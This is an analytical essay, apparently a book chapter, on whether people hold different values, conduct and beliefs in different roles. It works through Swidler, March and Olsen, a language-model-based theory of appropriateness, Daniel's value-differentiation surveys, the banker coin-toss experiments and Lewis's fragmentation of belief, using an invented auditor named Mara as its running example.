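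For *Talk of Love* (2001), Swidler interviewed 88 middle-class men and women in and around San Jose, California, about love and marriage. They used two pictures of love, which Swidler called mythic and prosaic. In the mythic picture, love is sudden and certain, there is one right person, and the couple overcome every obstacle and stay together for life. In the prosaic picture, love grows slowly, a person could be happy with any of several partners, and a good relationship takes continual work. Most of the interviewees said they didn't believe in the mythic picture, which they associated with films. Yet many of them used it a few minutes later to explain why they had married or why they would never leave.

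Swidler explained the switching by the structure of marriage. A person is either married or not, to one partner at a time, and supposedly for life, so deciding whether to marry or divorce is an all-or-nothing choice. The mythic picture suits that choice, while the prosaic picture is more useful for the dishes, moods and compromise of staying married from day to day. Her interviewees kept both pictures because they had to deal with both the choice and the daily life of marriage.

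Swidler's interviewees switched between views within a single role, that of husband or wife, while talking to a single interviewer. Tying each view to a role would therefore not remove the inconsistency. Each view would need to be tied to the question the person was trying to answer, such as whether to stay in the marriage.

Swidler also distinguished settled from unsettled lives. In settled periods, people can hold a loose collection of ideas and habits without much trouble. In unsettled periods, such as a revolution or a religious revival, movements offer explicit systems of belief and ask their followers to apply them everywhere. If Mara's congregation went through such a revival, its elders might begin to question how a member can serve the tax office at all, even though they used to find her arrangement ordinary.

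Interviews, however, reveal how people justify their actions, which may not be what motivates them. Stephen Vaisey made this argument in *Motivation and Justification* (2009), using surveys of American teenagers. Few could state clear principles behind their moral judgments, as Swidler would expect. But their choice from a short list of ways to decide what was right, such as doing what made them happy or following God's will, strongly predicted their later behaviour. People can therefore be inconsistent in what they say even though something more stable guides what they do.

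### The logic of appropriateness

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen outlined how a person gets from a situation to an act, which none of these writers explains. They contrasted a logic of consequences, in which people compare the likely results of their options, with a logic of appropriateness, in which they match a rule to their identity and situation. Mara asks a baker for receipts because she recognises an audit and knows that auditors ask for them, usually without calculating what would follow from waiving them.

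Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have turned this outline into a computational model. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) restates the model and contrasts it with theories in which people maximise a utility, a number that measures how much they want each outcome.

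In this model, a person's brain contains something like a large language model, a network that has absorbed her culture's language and continues any text in a likely way. She behaves like an actor playing herself. For example, a person named Mara predicts what Mara would do next, and then does it.

A decision begins when an observation enters a working memory, which the researchers call the global workspace. The model then adds items to the workspace one at a time. Some are memories, chosen for their similarity to what the workspace already contains. The network generates the others, as answers to questions:

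zₖ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁))

Here o is the observation, the z's are the items added so far, and φₖ turns them all into a question. The network p gives each possible answer a probability, and the model samples the next item, zₖ, from those probabilities. The last item is the act. The model then stores the whole sequence in memory, where it can serve as a precedent.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If the banana were replaced with a plate, she wouldn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network has already learned this.

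For social conduct, the important questions are the three that the researchers take from March and Olsen. Mara's answers might be these:

| Question | At the office | At her brother's table |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of situation is this? | An audit with receipts missing | A family meal at which he asks for a loan |
| What kind of person am I? | An auditor | His sister |
| What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? | Ask the baker for the receipts in writing | Lend the money and ask nothing |

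Both columns have the same network and stock of memories. The memories that come up and Mara's answer to the second question differ because they depend on salience, which is how active a role or membership is in a person's mind at a given moment. The questions describe the order in which the model uses information, and the researchers don't claim that people silently recite them.

The model therefore explains Mara's continuity without assuming that she has one ranking of values. In most economic theories, a person's preferences come first and explain her choices. Here a preference is a completion that the network produces from her memories, her identity and the company she is in. Leibo and colleagues mention someone who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later. A method that infers one fixed set of preferences from behaviour cannot represent this change, which their model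 attributes to a change in context or memories. Likewise, Mara's strictness with the baker and her ease with her brother need not both follow from an underlying ranking of impartiality and loyalty.

When her brother's file arrives, the second question has two good answers. As an invented example, suppose the network usually gives one act a probability of 95 per cent and another 5 per cent, but now gives each 50 per cent. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rises from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people experience this more even spread as a sense of conflict, and that deliberation is a learned habit of producing further steps until one answer stands out.

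Those steps may not lead to the best answer. In experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people read a table of figures about gun control and often misread it when the correct calculation went against their politics. Being good with numbers could make this worse, because it helped them explain away the unwelcome result. In the model, an active identity guides which memories and arguments come to mind next. If Mara thinks about the file as a sister, her skill as an auditor may help her find innocent explanations for the missing cash.

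The model also distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which they have absorbed through repetition and may be unable to put into words. An explicit norm works only when it comes to mind, and Leibo and colleagues think implicit norms tend to win when the two conflict. If Mara's office issued a rule against lending to relatives under investigation, she might follow it on a quiet afternoon but forget it when her brother rang while she was busy.

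The account fits Mara's behaviour at the office better than her behaviour with her family. Leibo and colleagues say their theory is mainly about the norms that govern conduct between strangers. In their 2024 paper, they add that what is appropriate within a family depends on the history of the people in it. Mara's habit of lending without questions may have begun when her brother lent to her in the same way. The model can store that memory, but knowing what sisters usually do would not be enough to predict her behaviour.

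### Common, useful and justified

These accounts give us strong reason to think that differences between roles are normal, but much weaker reason to think that they are rational or good. The same mechanisms would explain why Mara's colleague goes easy on firms that send him wine, without giving us any reason to approve. The firms never compare their audits, his employer doesn't see the bottles, and he has learned that men in his position accept such gifts in December.

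March and Olsen observed that rules of appropriateness have guided blood feuds and ethnic cleansing as well as heroism. Leibo and colleagues likewise accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour. In 2026 they describe the content of norms as largely arbitrary, meaning that it could have been different. If Mara's congregation might just as easily have favoured lawsuits, its preference for private settlement gives her at most a reason to expect certain reactions from its members.

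The usefulness of having two standards is a better defence of them than how common they are, provided we ask who benefits. Taxpayers benefit when auditors set family loyalty aside at work, since nobody then needs a relative in the tax office, and families benefit when a sister doesn't ask for receipts. This is a moral argument for having two standards, but it doesn't justify the wine policy, which benefits the colleague and a few firms and harms everyone else. The argument also works much better for Mara's usual weeks than for her brother's audit, where taxpayers and her family want opposite things.

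Functioning smoothly in several roles is also poor evidence that a person's judgments are consistent. Mara can tell her supervisor that one value always comes first and tell her brother that a different one does. As long as the two stay apart, she avoids conflict, but nobody will point out the contradiction. Leibo and colleagues would question whether any standard for correcting her exists outside social life, since they regard rationality itself as a norm that communities uphold.

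### Can the theory be wrong?

The theory that people apply the standards of whichever identity is active may explain every switch between standards without predicting any. If Mara questions her brother's cash sales, we can say her identity as an auditor was active, and if she lets them pass, we can say her identity as a sister was. No act could count against the theory as long as we infer the identity from the act. Economists have the same problem when they redescribe a person's options until her choices look consistent.

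Leibo and colleagues make the worry more pressing by claiming that their model can reproduce everything that theories of utility explain. They conclude that it is preferable because it is simpler, with one mechanism and no need to specify a person's preferences from outside. The mechanism is simple to state, but the network contains a whole culture's learned associations and the memories contain a lifetime of experience, so the model has at least as much room as a utility function to fit whatever happens. Matching the scope of utility theories is also a doubtful advantage if those theories already explain too much.

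Evidence could contradict some parts of the theory. It predicts that a person will become steadily more likely to switch to a different act as more of her relevant memories show others choosing it. It also predicts that newcomers to a group will pick up its norms by watching whom the members criticise, and that distraction will disrupt conduct based on a recently learned rule but not conduct based on long habit. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they don't take their model to describe what people are really like and that a theory should be judged by its usefulness. That makes these predictions more important, because they are a large part of what the model could be useful for.

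A fair test of switches between roles would have to establish which role is active before the person acts, rather than infer it from the act. A researcher could have some auditors write about their families for ten minutes and others about their work, check which role was on their minds, and then give them all the same file. If the check showed that different roles were active but the two groups questioned the cash sales equally often, the change of role would not have changed the answer.

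## How far values and conduct differ between roles

Most researchers who study this question use questionnaires to ask people what matters to them in a particular role. A few run experiments in which they remind people of one of their roles and then observe their behavior. People's answers vary with the role, and sometimes their behavior does too. How inconsistent people are depends on which kind of consistency we mean, and on how much their answers would vary if they were asked about the same role twice.

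### Three kinds of consistency

Suppose Mara and another auditor, Jonas, rate how important impartiality and loyalty are to them on a scale from 1 to 6, once for work and once for family life. Their ratings are invented:

| | Impartiality at work | Impartiality with family | Loyalty at work | Loyalty with family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Jonas | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Absolute consistency means giving a value the same importance in every role. Mara and Jonas both lack it, since each rates impartiality two points lower at home. Ipsative consistency means ranking one's own values in the same order in every role. They lack this too, because both rank impartiality first at work and loyalty first at home. Differential consistency means keeping the same standing relative to other people. They are perfectly consistent in this sense, because Mara rates each value higher than Jonas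 does, both at work and at home.

Psychologists usually measure differential consistency with a correlation. It is 1 if people's ratings of a value in one role perfectly predict their ratings of it in another, 0 if they don't help predict them at all, and negative if people who rate the value highly in one role tend to rate it low in the other. The correlation can't show whether Mara has one ranking or several, because it could still be 1 if everyone in her office moved loyalty from last place at work to first place at home.

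### What pupils value as students and as family members

The psychologist Ella Daniel and her colleagues adapted Schwartz's survey to particular roles. In their Values in Context Questionnaire, pupils rate statements such as "as a student, it is important to me to be creative" from 1 to 6. They also rate the same statements "as a family member" and "as an Israeli" or "as a German". Twelve items cover four of Schwartz's ten values, one from each side of his circle: achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction. For benevolence, pupils rate how important it is to be honest, helpful and forgiving.

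Each role has its own page, which makes it harder for pupils to compare their answers across roles. The researchers also subtract each pupil's average rating in a role from each of that pupil's ratings in the role. Otherwise, a pupil who rates everything highly "as a German" would seem to care more about every value in that role.

Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues (2012), in *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*, compared how 3,497 pupils in Israel and Germany rated values in different roles. Across the whole sample, pupils on average rated benevolence highest as family members and as citizens but achievement highest as students, so as a group they lacked ipsative consistency. The shifts were modest. Pupils rated achievement between a quarter and half a point higher as students than as family members, depending on their country and whether their families had immigrated.

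In earlier work by Daniel and Knafo, some young people rated their values in only one role, which the researchers picked at random. The averages for each role were much the same as when participants rated several roles. This suggests that the differences don't arise just because pupils who see the same twelve items three times assume that the researchers want three different answers.

In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel and colleagues measured differential consistency by giving their questionnaire to 2,350 pupils from the majority populations of Israel and Germany. They dropped pupils who had given every value the same importance in one of the roles, which left 2,008. The correlations between roles were all positive, ranging from .21 to .60, and averaged .42 in Israel and .52 in Germany.

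These averages indicate only moderate consistency between roles. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, about 64 per cent of the Israeli pupils and 67 per cent of the German pupils who rate a value above average in one role also rate it above average in another. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. A pupil who cares more than most about achievement at school probably does so at home too, but there are many exceptions.

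The paper also gives an average for each value in each country, and readers can easily misunderstand these figures. The German average for achievement is .64, although the three correlations behind it are .55, .54 and .60. The higher number appears to be a Fisher z score, which statisticians use to average and compare correlations:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The three correlations average .56, which the formula converts to roughly .64. On the ordinary scale, the averages for single values range from about .32 for benevolence in Israel to .56 for achievement in Germany.

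### How much of the difference is error

Nobody answers a questionnaire with perfect accuracy. A pupil might read "successful" as being about marks on one page and about football on the next, or lose interest halfway down. Such errors lower the correlation between two roles even if the pupil's values are identical in both. Researchers can estimate the correlation they would have found without error:

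corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability in role 1 × reliability in role 2)

Reliability ranges from 0, when a measure contains only error, to 1, when it contains none. One estimate of it comes from how well the three items for a value agree with one another. In *One and Not the Same* this estimate averaged .65, which is rather low. Another estimate comes from repeating the questionnaire. In a pilot study, 48 pupils answered it twice, 24 days apart, and their two sets of answers correlated at .49.

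| | Observed correlation between roles | Corrected with .65 | Corrected with .49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli majority | .42 | .65 | .86 |
| German majority | .52 | .80 | above 1 |

If the reliability is .65, values still differ clearly between roles in Israel and less so in Germany. If it is .49, the difference nearly disappears in Israel and disappears entirely in Germany, since no true correlation can exceed 1. Daniel and colleagues conclude that the correlations between roles are generally lower than the correlation between repeated answers. But the German pupils' answers about two different roles agreed slightly better than the pilot group's answers about the same role a few weeks apart.

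The retest figure is probably too low to be a fair standard. Some pupils may really have changed their minds in the 24 days between tests, whereas they rated all their roles in one sitting and one mood. They could also remember the answers they had given two pages earlier for another role, yet they still answered differently. With only 48 pupils, the true retest correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about .25 to .7. Schwartz and colleagues obtained retest correlations of .66 to .88 over two weeks with a different questionnaire. It would help to have pupils rate the same role twice in one session, with other questions in between, and compare the result with their ratings of two roles.

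Random error is a much weaker objection to the shifts in average ratings. Careless pupils tick too high about as often as they tick too low, so their mistakes should largely cancel out in a large sample and would not make a whole country's pupils rate achievement higher as students than as family members. We can therefore be fairly confident that the importance of a value depends on the role. There is much weaker evidence that pupils' ranking also changes between roles, so that the pupil who values achievement most as a student is not the one who values it most as a family member.

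### Immigrants whose ratings reversed

*One and Not the Same* also covers 2,016 pupils from four minorities: Arab citizens of Israel, immigrants from the former Soviet Union to Israel and to Germany, and Turkish immigrants to Germany. Many of the pupils counted as immigrants were born in the new country to immigrant parents. All the minority pupils also rated their values in a fourth role, as members of their ethnic group.

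Minority pupils meet one set of expectations at home and often another at school, so we might expect their values to differ more between roles. For family, school and country, this was hardly true in Germany and only slightly true in Israel. The ratings they gave as members of their ethnic group were another matter:

| Group | Average correlation among family, school and country | Conformity and self-direction: correlations of ethnic group with other roles |
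|---|---|---|
| Israeli majority | .42 | not asked |
| German majority | .52 | not asked |
| Soviet immigrants to Israel | .35 | .33 to .48 |
| Arab citizens of Israel | .33 | .24 to .48 |
| Soviet immigrants to Germany | .53 | −.41 to −.23 |
| Turkish immigrants to Germany | .44 | −.37 to −.32 |

In Germany, a Turkish girl who valued independence more than her classmates in her role as a student tended to value it less than they did in her role as a Turkish immigrant. Her standing relative to others reversed, so she was doing more than adjusting a value to fit the occasion. This reversal occurred only for conformity and self-direction. How much participants valued benevolence as members of their ethnic group was almost unrelated to how much they valued it in other roles. The value they placed on achievement carried over from one role to another among the Turkish pupils, but hardly at all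 among the Soviet immigrants.

Daniel and colleagues suggest that these pupils experience conforming to their ethnic culture as independence from everyone else. A boy who observes Ramadan in a German school, for instance, obeys his community while standing apart from his class. They add that German policy long encouraged immigrants to live separately, while Israel pressed newcomers to assimilate, and that Turkish and Russian culture may be further from German culture than Russian and Arab culture are from Israeli culture. The language of the questionnaire could also matter, since the Turkish pupils answered in German and the Arab pupils in Arabic, though most of the Soviet immigrants answered in the majority's language in both countries and only those in Germany showed the reversal.

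The reversal might also have appeared because someone switched the conformity and self-direction items on the page about ethnic groups in the German version, since people who rate one of these values highly tend to rate the other low. This is only a suspicion, because a switch would not explain the results for benevolence. Still, nobody had predicted the reversal, and the researchers ask for a replication. Until there is one, the reversal is weak support for the idea that immigrants hold opposite values in different communities.

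### Who differs most between roles

Some people's ratings barely change between roles, and others' change a lot. To compare them, Daniel and colleagues gave each pupil a score for value differentiation in *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*. They took the pupil's three ratings of achievement, as a family member, a student and a citizen, and calculated their standard deviation, a measure of how far apart they lie. They did the same for the other three values and averaged the results:

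differentiation = (SD of achievement + SD of benevolence + SD of conformity + SD of self-direction) ÷ 4

A pupil whose adjusted ratings of achievement in three roles are −1, 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1 for that value. If all three ratings are 0, the standard deviation is 0.

Pupils aged about 16 scored .93 on average, and those aged about 11 scored .83. The researchers think younger children tend to regard a value as simply right or wrong, while older ones can accept that it matters more in some settings than in others. But they did not measure this thinking directly, and older pupils also have more roles to keep apart, which might explain the difference.

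Immigrants scored slightly higher on differentiation than the majority, by .15 of a standard deviation in Israel and .11 in Germany, which are small gaps by the usual conventions. The Israeli gap came from pupils who had themselves immigrated. Pupils born in Israel to immigrant parents scored almost the same as majority pupils their age. Daniel and colleagues argue that immigration probably causes differentiation rather than the other way round, because the parents decided to move, and their children's values are unlikely to have influenced that decision. This reasoning seems right, but recent immigrants may also misread more of the items. They could answer in Russian, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

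Every misread item raises the score, and a pupil who ticks boxes at random gets a high one. The score is useful for comparing groups, but we can't use it to measure how much a person's values really differ between roles, because we don't know what pupils would score if they rated the same role three times.

### Reminding bankers of their work

Questionnaires record only what people say they value, so researchers have to watch people act to learn whether conduct changes. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home and in games. A child's honesty in one kind of test only weakly predicted honesty in another, with correlations of around .2. These low correlations exaggerate how much children change from place to place, because a single act is a noisy measure of honesty. The study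 also compared places and temptations more than roles.

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, came much closer to testing a role by itself. According to the University of Zurich, where all three worked, they recruited about 200 bank employees. Some answered questions about their jobs, and others answered questions about their leisure, such as how much television they watched. To check that the job questions had made people think about banking, the researchers asked both groups to complete word fragments. Those asked about their jobs produced more banking words.

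Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand which side would win about $20 on each toss. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but an honest group should report wins on about half its tosses. At one large international bank, employees who had answered questions about leisure reported 51.6 per cent wins, close to chance, while those who had answered questions about work reported 58.2 per cent. For every three people, the work group reported roughly two more wins than the leisure group.

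Cohn and colleagues ran similar experiments with employees in other industries and with students, and reminding them of work or banking did not make them more dishonest. The researchers concluded that the culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty. If so, the bankers, like Mara's colleague who takes wine from the firms he audits, are generally decent people who apply a lower standard in one role.

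The first of two doubts about this conclusion concerns what the reports mean. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued that the data allow another interpretation. In Mara's terms, people can change their conduct between roles without changing their values. A trader who is thinking about his job might treat the coin tosses as a contest with badly written rules and still value honesty as much as he does at home.

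The other doubt is whether the effect is general. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with other bankers. Bankers who were reminded of their work were not significantly more dishonest than those who weren't. FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists the replication as a failure.

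However, the new experiment was an imperfect test of the old one. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many of the others worried about what the results might show. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks with a history of misconduct were the least likely to let their employees participate, and that the bank in their own study had been involved in trading and investment. Rahwan and colleagues accept that probably only banks with a sound culture took part, and advise policymakers to be cautious about extending the 2014 result to other bankers.

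At one bank, employees who were reminded of their work reported more wins, while at two others the reminder made no detectable difference. The reply by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal may well be correct, but it narrows their claim. If the effect depends on the bank, then it comes from the norms of a particular workplace, and thinking of oneself as a banker is not enough to produce it. That would fit the general idea that people act on the standards of whichever role is active, but it also means that we can't predict what someone will do from the name of the role alone.

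### Switching between cultures

Psychologists have run many more experiments on people who know two cultures well. In *Multicultural Minds* (2000), Ying-yi Hong and colleagues showed students in Hong Kong either American images, such as the US flag, or Chinese ones, such as a dragon. The students then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and explained why it was there. Those who had seen Chinese images more often pointed to the other fish, saying for instance that they were chasing it, while those who had seen American images put more weight on the fish itself, which might be leading the way. Hong and colleagues called this cultural frame switching. They argued that a person can have two systems of ideas that partly contradict each other, and that cues in the surroundings activate one or the other.

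Later researchers found similar effects, though not always in the same direction. In 2002, Verónica Benet-Martínez and colleagues found that the direction of the switch depended on how Chinese Americans saw their two cultures. Those who thought the cultures were compatible gave more Chinese explanations after Chinese images and more American ones after American images. Those who thought they were opposed did the reverse, as if resisting the reminder. This looks similar to the result for immigrant pupils in Germany, whose ratings as members of their ethnic group ran counter to their ratings in other roles. Also in 2002, Michael Ross and colleagues used language as the cue and found that Chinese-born students in Canada described themselves in more collective terms when writing in Chinese than in English.

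None of this shows that people's values change very much. Explaining a fish's position is a judgment about causes, and a student could explain it differently without caring any more or less about her family. In 2008, Daphna Oyserman and Spike Lee pooled dozens of experiments in which researchers had prompted people to think in individualist or collectivist terms. The prompts had moderate effects on how people thought and related to others, but only small effects on their values. Even these effects may be overestimated, because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, and several famous effects of subtle reminders have since failed to replicate in larger studies.

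A reminder in a laboratory is also very weak compared with a real role. Hong's students looked at some pictures for a few minutes, whereas Mara works with a supervisor down the corridor, a statute on the shelf and fifteen years of habit. Small effects in these experiments are therefore compatible with large differences in ordinary life, but they aren't evidence for them.

### Does it harm people to differ between roles?

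Many psychologists expected that having a different self in each role would be harmful. People seem to want a consistent view of themselves, which helps them predict what they will do and how others will respond to them. But someone with several selves might be better equipped for different tasks.

In *The Divided Self* (1993), Eileen Donahue and colleagues asked students to rate how well 60 traits described them in each of five roles: student, friend, romantic partner, son or daughter, and worker. They then calculated how much each student's ratings differed between roles. Students whose ratings differed more tended to have lower self-esteem and to be more depressed and anxious. In a second study, which followed women into middle age, those whose self-descriptions differed more between roles had a history of poorer emotional adjustment and had changed roles more often. Donahue and colleagues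 concluded that such differences are a sign of fragmentation rather than useful specialisation.

In 2006, Brendan Baird, Kimdy Le and Richard Lucas raised a statistical problem with findings that link consistency across roles to wellbeing. A person's average rating limits how much their ratings can vary. Someone who averages 5 out of 5 for "reliable" must have chosen 5 in every role, while someone who averages 3 could have chosen 1 as a son and 5 as a worker. People with high self-esteem tend to give themselves high marks for good traits and low marks for bad ones, which leaves them little room to vary. They will seem more consistent than people with low self-esteem even if consistency has no benefit. When Baird and colleagues took average ratings into account, most of the relationship between variability and wellbeing disappeared.

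Daniel, Boehnke and Knafo-Noam (2016), in *Value differentiation and Self-Esteem among Majority and Immigrant Youth*, studied 4,007 Israeli adolescents aged 11 to 18. They calculated value differentiation in the way described above and measured self-esteem with five statements such as "I take a positive attitude toward myself". Adolescents whose values differed more between roles tended to have lower self-esteem. The correlation was −.26, so value differentiation accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in self-esteem.

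The link between differentiation and lower self-esteem was stronger among younger adolescents. At about age 12, each additional point of differentiation went with self-esteem that was 0.63 points lower on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.38 points lower at 17. The link was strongest, at 1.23 points, among younger adolescents who had immigrated from the former Soviet Union. It was no stronger among Arab adolescents than among the majority. The researchers think this is because most Arab adolescents live in Arab towns and attend Arab schools, so they don't have to switch between cultures every day. These differences between groups are statistically reliable but small. Including all of them in the analysis raised the share of variation in self-esteem it explained from 7.5 to 8.3 per cent.

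To address the criticism by Baird, Le and Lucas, Daniel and colleagues used the average importance of each value to predict how much a person's ratings of it should vary. They then repeated the analysis using only the variation that average importance did not explain, and the results did not change. This is good evidence that the finding does not simply repeat the problem with Anna and Ben.

But the correction doesn't deal with careless answers. The adolescents rated their self-esteem at 6.15 out of 7 on average. Someone who ticks at random will average about 4 on self-esteem and also score high on differentiation. A few such people in every class could create part of the correlation. Younger pupils and recent immigrants, who showed the strongest relationship, are also the most likely to misunderstand a question or get tired of it. The researchers could have checked for this by including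 negatively worded statements, but they used only the five positive ones because these work better across languages.

The adolescents answered only once, so we can't tell cause from effect. Having different values at home and at school might make a girl feel confused about who she is. Just as plausibly, a girl who thinks little of herself might try harder to be whatever each group wants. Trouble with her parents might also lead to both the differing values and the doubts about herself.

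### What adults report

Daniel and Crabtree (2014), in *Value Differentiation and Sexual Orientation*, gave 93 Israeli students with an average age of 25 a version of the questionnaire covering their roles as student, friend, romantic partner, and man or woman. They included a group of gay men because gay men may be accepted in some parts of their lives but not in others, and so may learn to keep those parts separate.

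The students' priorities changed with the role, as the pupils' had. The gay men, for example, put universalism far above their other values as students, but below benevolence and hedonism as partners. Heterosexual students had similar priorities in the roles that both groups shared. But the gay men's values differed more between roles, with an average differentiation of 1.03 compared with .90 for heterosexual men and women. The evidence for this gap is not very strong, because it was significant in a comparison of the gay men with all the heterosexual students, but not in the overall test of the three groups.

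Heterosexual men and women whose values differed more between roles were less satisfied with their lives. The gay men showed no such relationship, and if anything, those whose values differed more were more satisfied. Daniel and Crabtree suggest that differing between roles harms people less if they see it as a sensible response to their situation. A man who is open with his friends and guarded with his professors may have good reasons for both, and may still feel like himself. But the sample included only 29 gay men, and the researchers warn that they could have missed a real relationship.

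The suggestion is still worth taking seriously because it would explain why the relationship weakens with age. Older adolescents are better at finding a description that covers their differences across roles, such as "I'm flexible", or at explaining them. On this account, harm comes from differences that a person can't make sense of. Mara can explain why she asks a baker for receipts and doesn't ask her brother, so a large gap between her ratings of impartiality at work and at home need not trouble her.

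### Groups that seem incompatible

If that is right, researchers should ask people how well their groups fit together, as well as measure how far their ratings differ. Psychologists who study bicultural people define identity integration as seeing one's two cultures as compatible and free of tension. *Integration of social identities in the self (2007)* describes integration as a gradual process with four stages. A person first expects to join a group, then sees herself as a member, then keeps the new membership separate from her old ones, and finally connects them. Separation of roles might then be a normal phase for a new immigrant or employee, and a survey taken during that phase would make it look like a permanent trait.

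Roth, Steffens and Strack (2025), in *Multiple social identities*, found that people with two groups that seemed incompatible identified with one more strongly than with the other, and showed more bias between them. Incompatible here means that the groups' norms, values, traits or goals contradict each other. In two studies, participants named two of their own groups that were either compatible or incompatible. In a third, they named two groups they identified with to different degrees and rated how compatible these were. In a fourth, the researchers changed how compatible two groups seemed.

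So they tended to take sides. If Mara came to see her office and her congregation as opponents, we should expect her to drift towards one and think less well of the other. This differs from keeping two sets of values and applying each in its place. The four studies were small, with 40 to 81 participants each, and only the last could show that incompatibility causes the change. Loughnane, Roth and colleagues found some further support in *From Student to Employee*, where the compatibility of the two groups predicted how much 269 employed former students identified with each. Neither project shows whether taking sides makes people happier or unhappier than staying divided.

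Outside the laboratory, conflicts between roles and groups are common, but they seldom concern values. Jones and Hynie (2017), in *Similarly Torn, Differentially Shorn?*, asked 116 Canadian psychology students about the most troubling conflict between two of their identities, and 89 (77 per cent) had experienced one. The most common conflict was between roles, such as student and employee. Only five students described a conflict between ethnicity and nationality, and one between sexuality and religion. When students explained the trouble, 28 mentioned finding enough time, the most frequent answer, while 16 mentioned other people's expectations or beliefs and 6 mentioned their own.

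The students most often tried to balance the two identities. Others avoided the problem or concentrated on one identity at the expense of the other. In a second study, Jones and Hynie asked 205 students who had experienced particular conflicts how they had dealt with them. Balancing was again the most common strategy and avoidance the least common. Students whose studies conflicted with a job were more likely to choose one over the other than students torn between family and friends, or between ethnicity and nationality. That makes sense, since a student can give up a job more easily than a family relationship.

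Of the 89 students in the first study, 21 said their conflict was over. The most common explanations were that they had changed their attitude or changed the way they lived, each given by seven students. Neither explanation was about finding more time. Students who changed their attitude may have ranked their values differently, or they may have kept the same ranking and worried less, but their short answers don't show which.

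## Beliefs held in one role and not in another

The philosopher David Lewis, who taught at Princeton, used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis used his mistake to explain how someone can have inconsistent beliefs and still reason sensibly most of the time.

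Conflicting beliefs across roles are harder to defend than conflicting values. Mara can value impartiality more as an auditor than as a sister, but whether her brother declares all his cash sales doesn't depend on which role she is in. If she believes as his sister that he does and as an auditor that he doesn't, one of her beliefs is false.

### Lewis's fragments

Lewis described his beliefs as broken into overlapping fragments, each consistent, which came into action in different situations. This view is called fragmentation. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, adds some behaviour to the example:

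| | On Nassau Street | By the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in use | The street runs east–west, and the railway is parallel to it | The railway runs north–south, and the street is parallel to it |
| What follows | The railway runs east–west | The street runs north–south |
| Where he points to show north | Across the street | Along the tracks |

Neither column contains a contradiction. Lewis's belief that the street and railway are parallel is in both fragments, so it always guides him, while his other two beliefs each guide him only some of the time. He never noticed that the three beliefs were inconsistent because no situation brought them all to mind.

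Inconsistent beliefs threaten to cause a further problem, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement whatsoever. Let p be "the railway runs north–south" and q be "the moon is made of cheese":

1. p.
2. Therefore, p or q.
3. Not-p.
4. Therefore, q.

Lewis believed p, and his beliefs about the street implied not-p. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If people believed everything that follows from all their beliefs taken together, Lewis would therefore have believed every statement, including that the moon is made of cheese.

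Fragmentation prevents this by allowing inferences only within a fragment. On Lewis's account, a person believes something if it is true according to at least one of her fragments. Line 2 is true according to the railway fragment and line 3 according to the street fragment, but line 4 follows only from the two together, so it isn't true according to either fragment. For the same reason, Lewis could believe p and believe not-p without believing "p and not-p". Williams rejected a similar inference about obligations, called agglomeration, in which being obliged to do each of two things implies being obliged to do both.

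The barrier also blocks useful inferences. Egan describes a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't use that knowledge. Mara may do something similar. As an auditor she knows that firms paid mostly in cash often under-report their sales, and as a sister she knows that her brother's customers mostly pay in cash. She could know both for years without wondering about his tax.

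Lewis behaved like someone who used one sensible map on the street and another on the train. Egan therefore objects to the simpler description of Lewis as having one inconsistent set of beliefs that he used all the time. Lewis didn't walk around Princeton like a man who thought its geometry was impossible, if we can even imagine what that would look like.

Once Lewis put the three beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. He kept the belief that the fragments shared and gave up the two on which they differed. So a person who notices a conflict between two roles doesn't always have to decide which role's belief was right.

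### Which beliefs are active, and when

Philosophers often compare belief to a map that a person steers by. Egan borrows a variation from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which a person has an atlas and steers by different maps at different times. Predicting what someone will do then requires knowing when they use each map as well as which maps they have, because two people could have the same atlas and use its maps on different occasions.

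Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a witness to a crime whose beliefs about the culprit depend on her task. When she looks at a line-up, she confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces. When she works with a police artist, she just as confidently describes a fat man with no beard. She never hesitates, so it would be wrong to call her uncertain. It would be true that she believes both that he had a beard and that he didn't, but that description leaves out which belief she uses for which task. It would fit a second witness, who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones, equally well.

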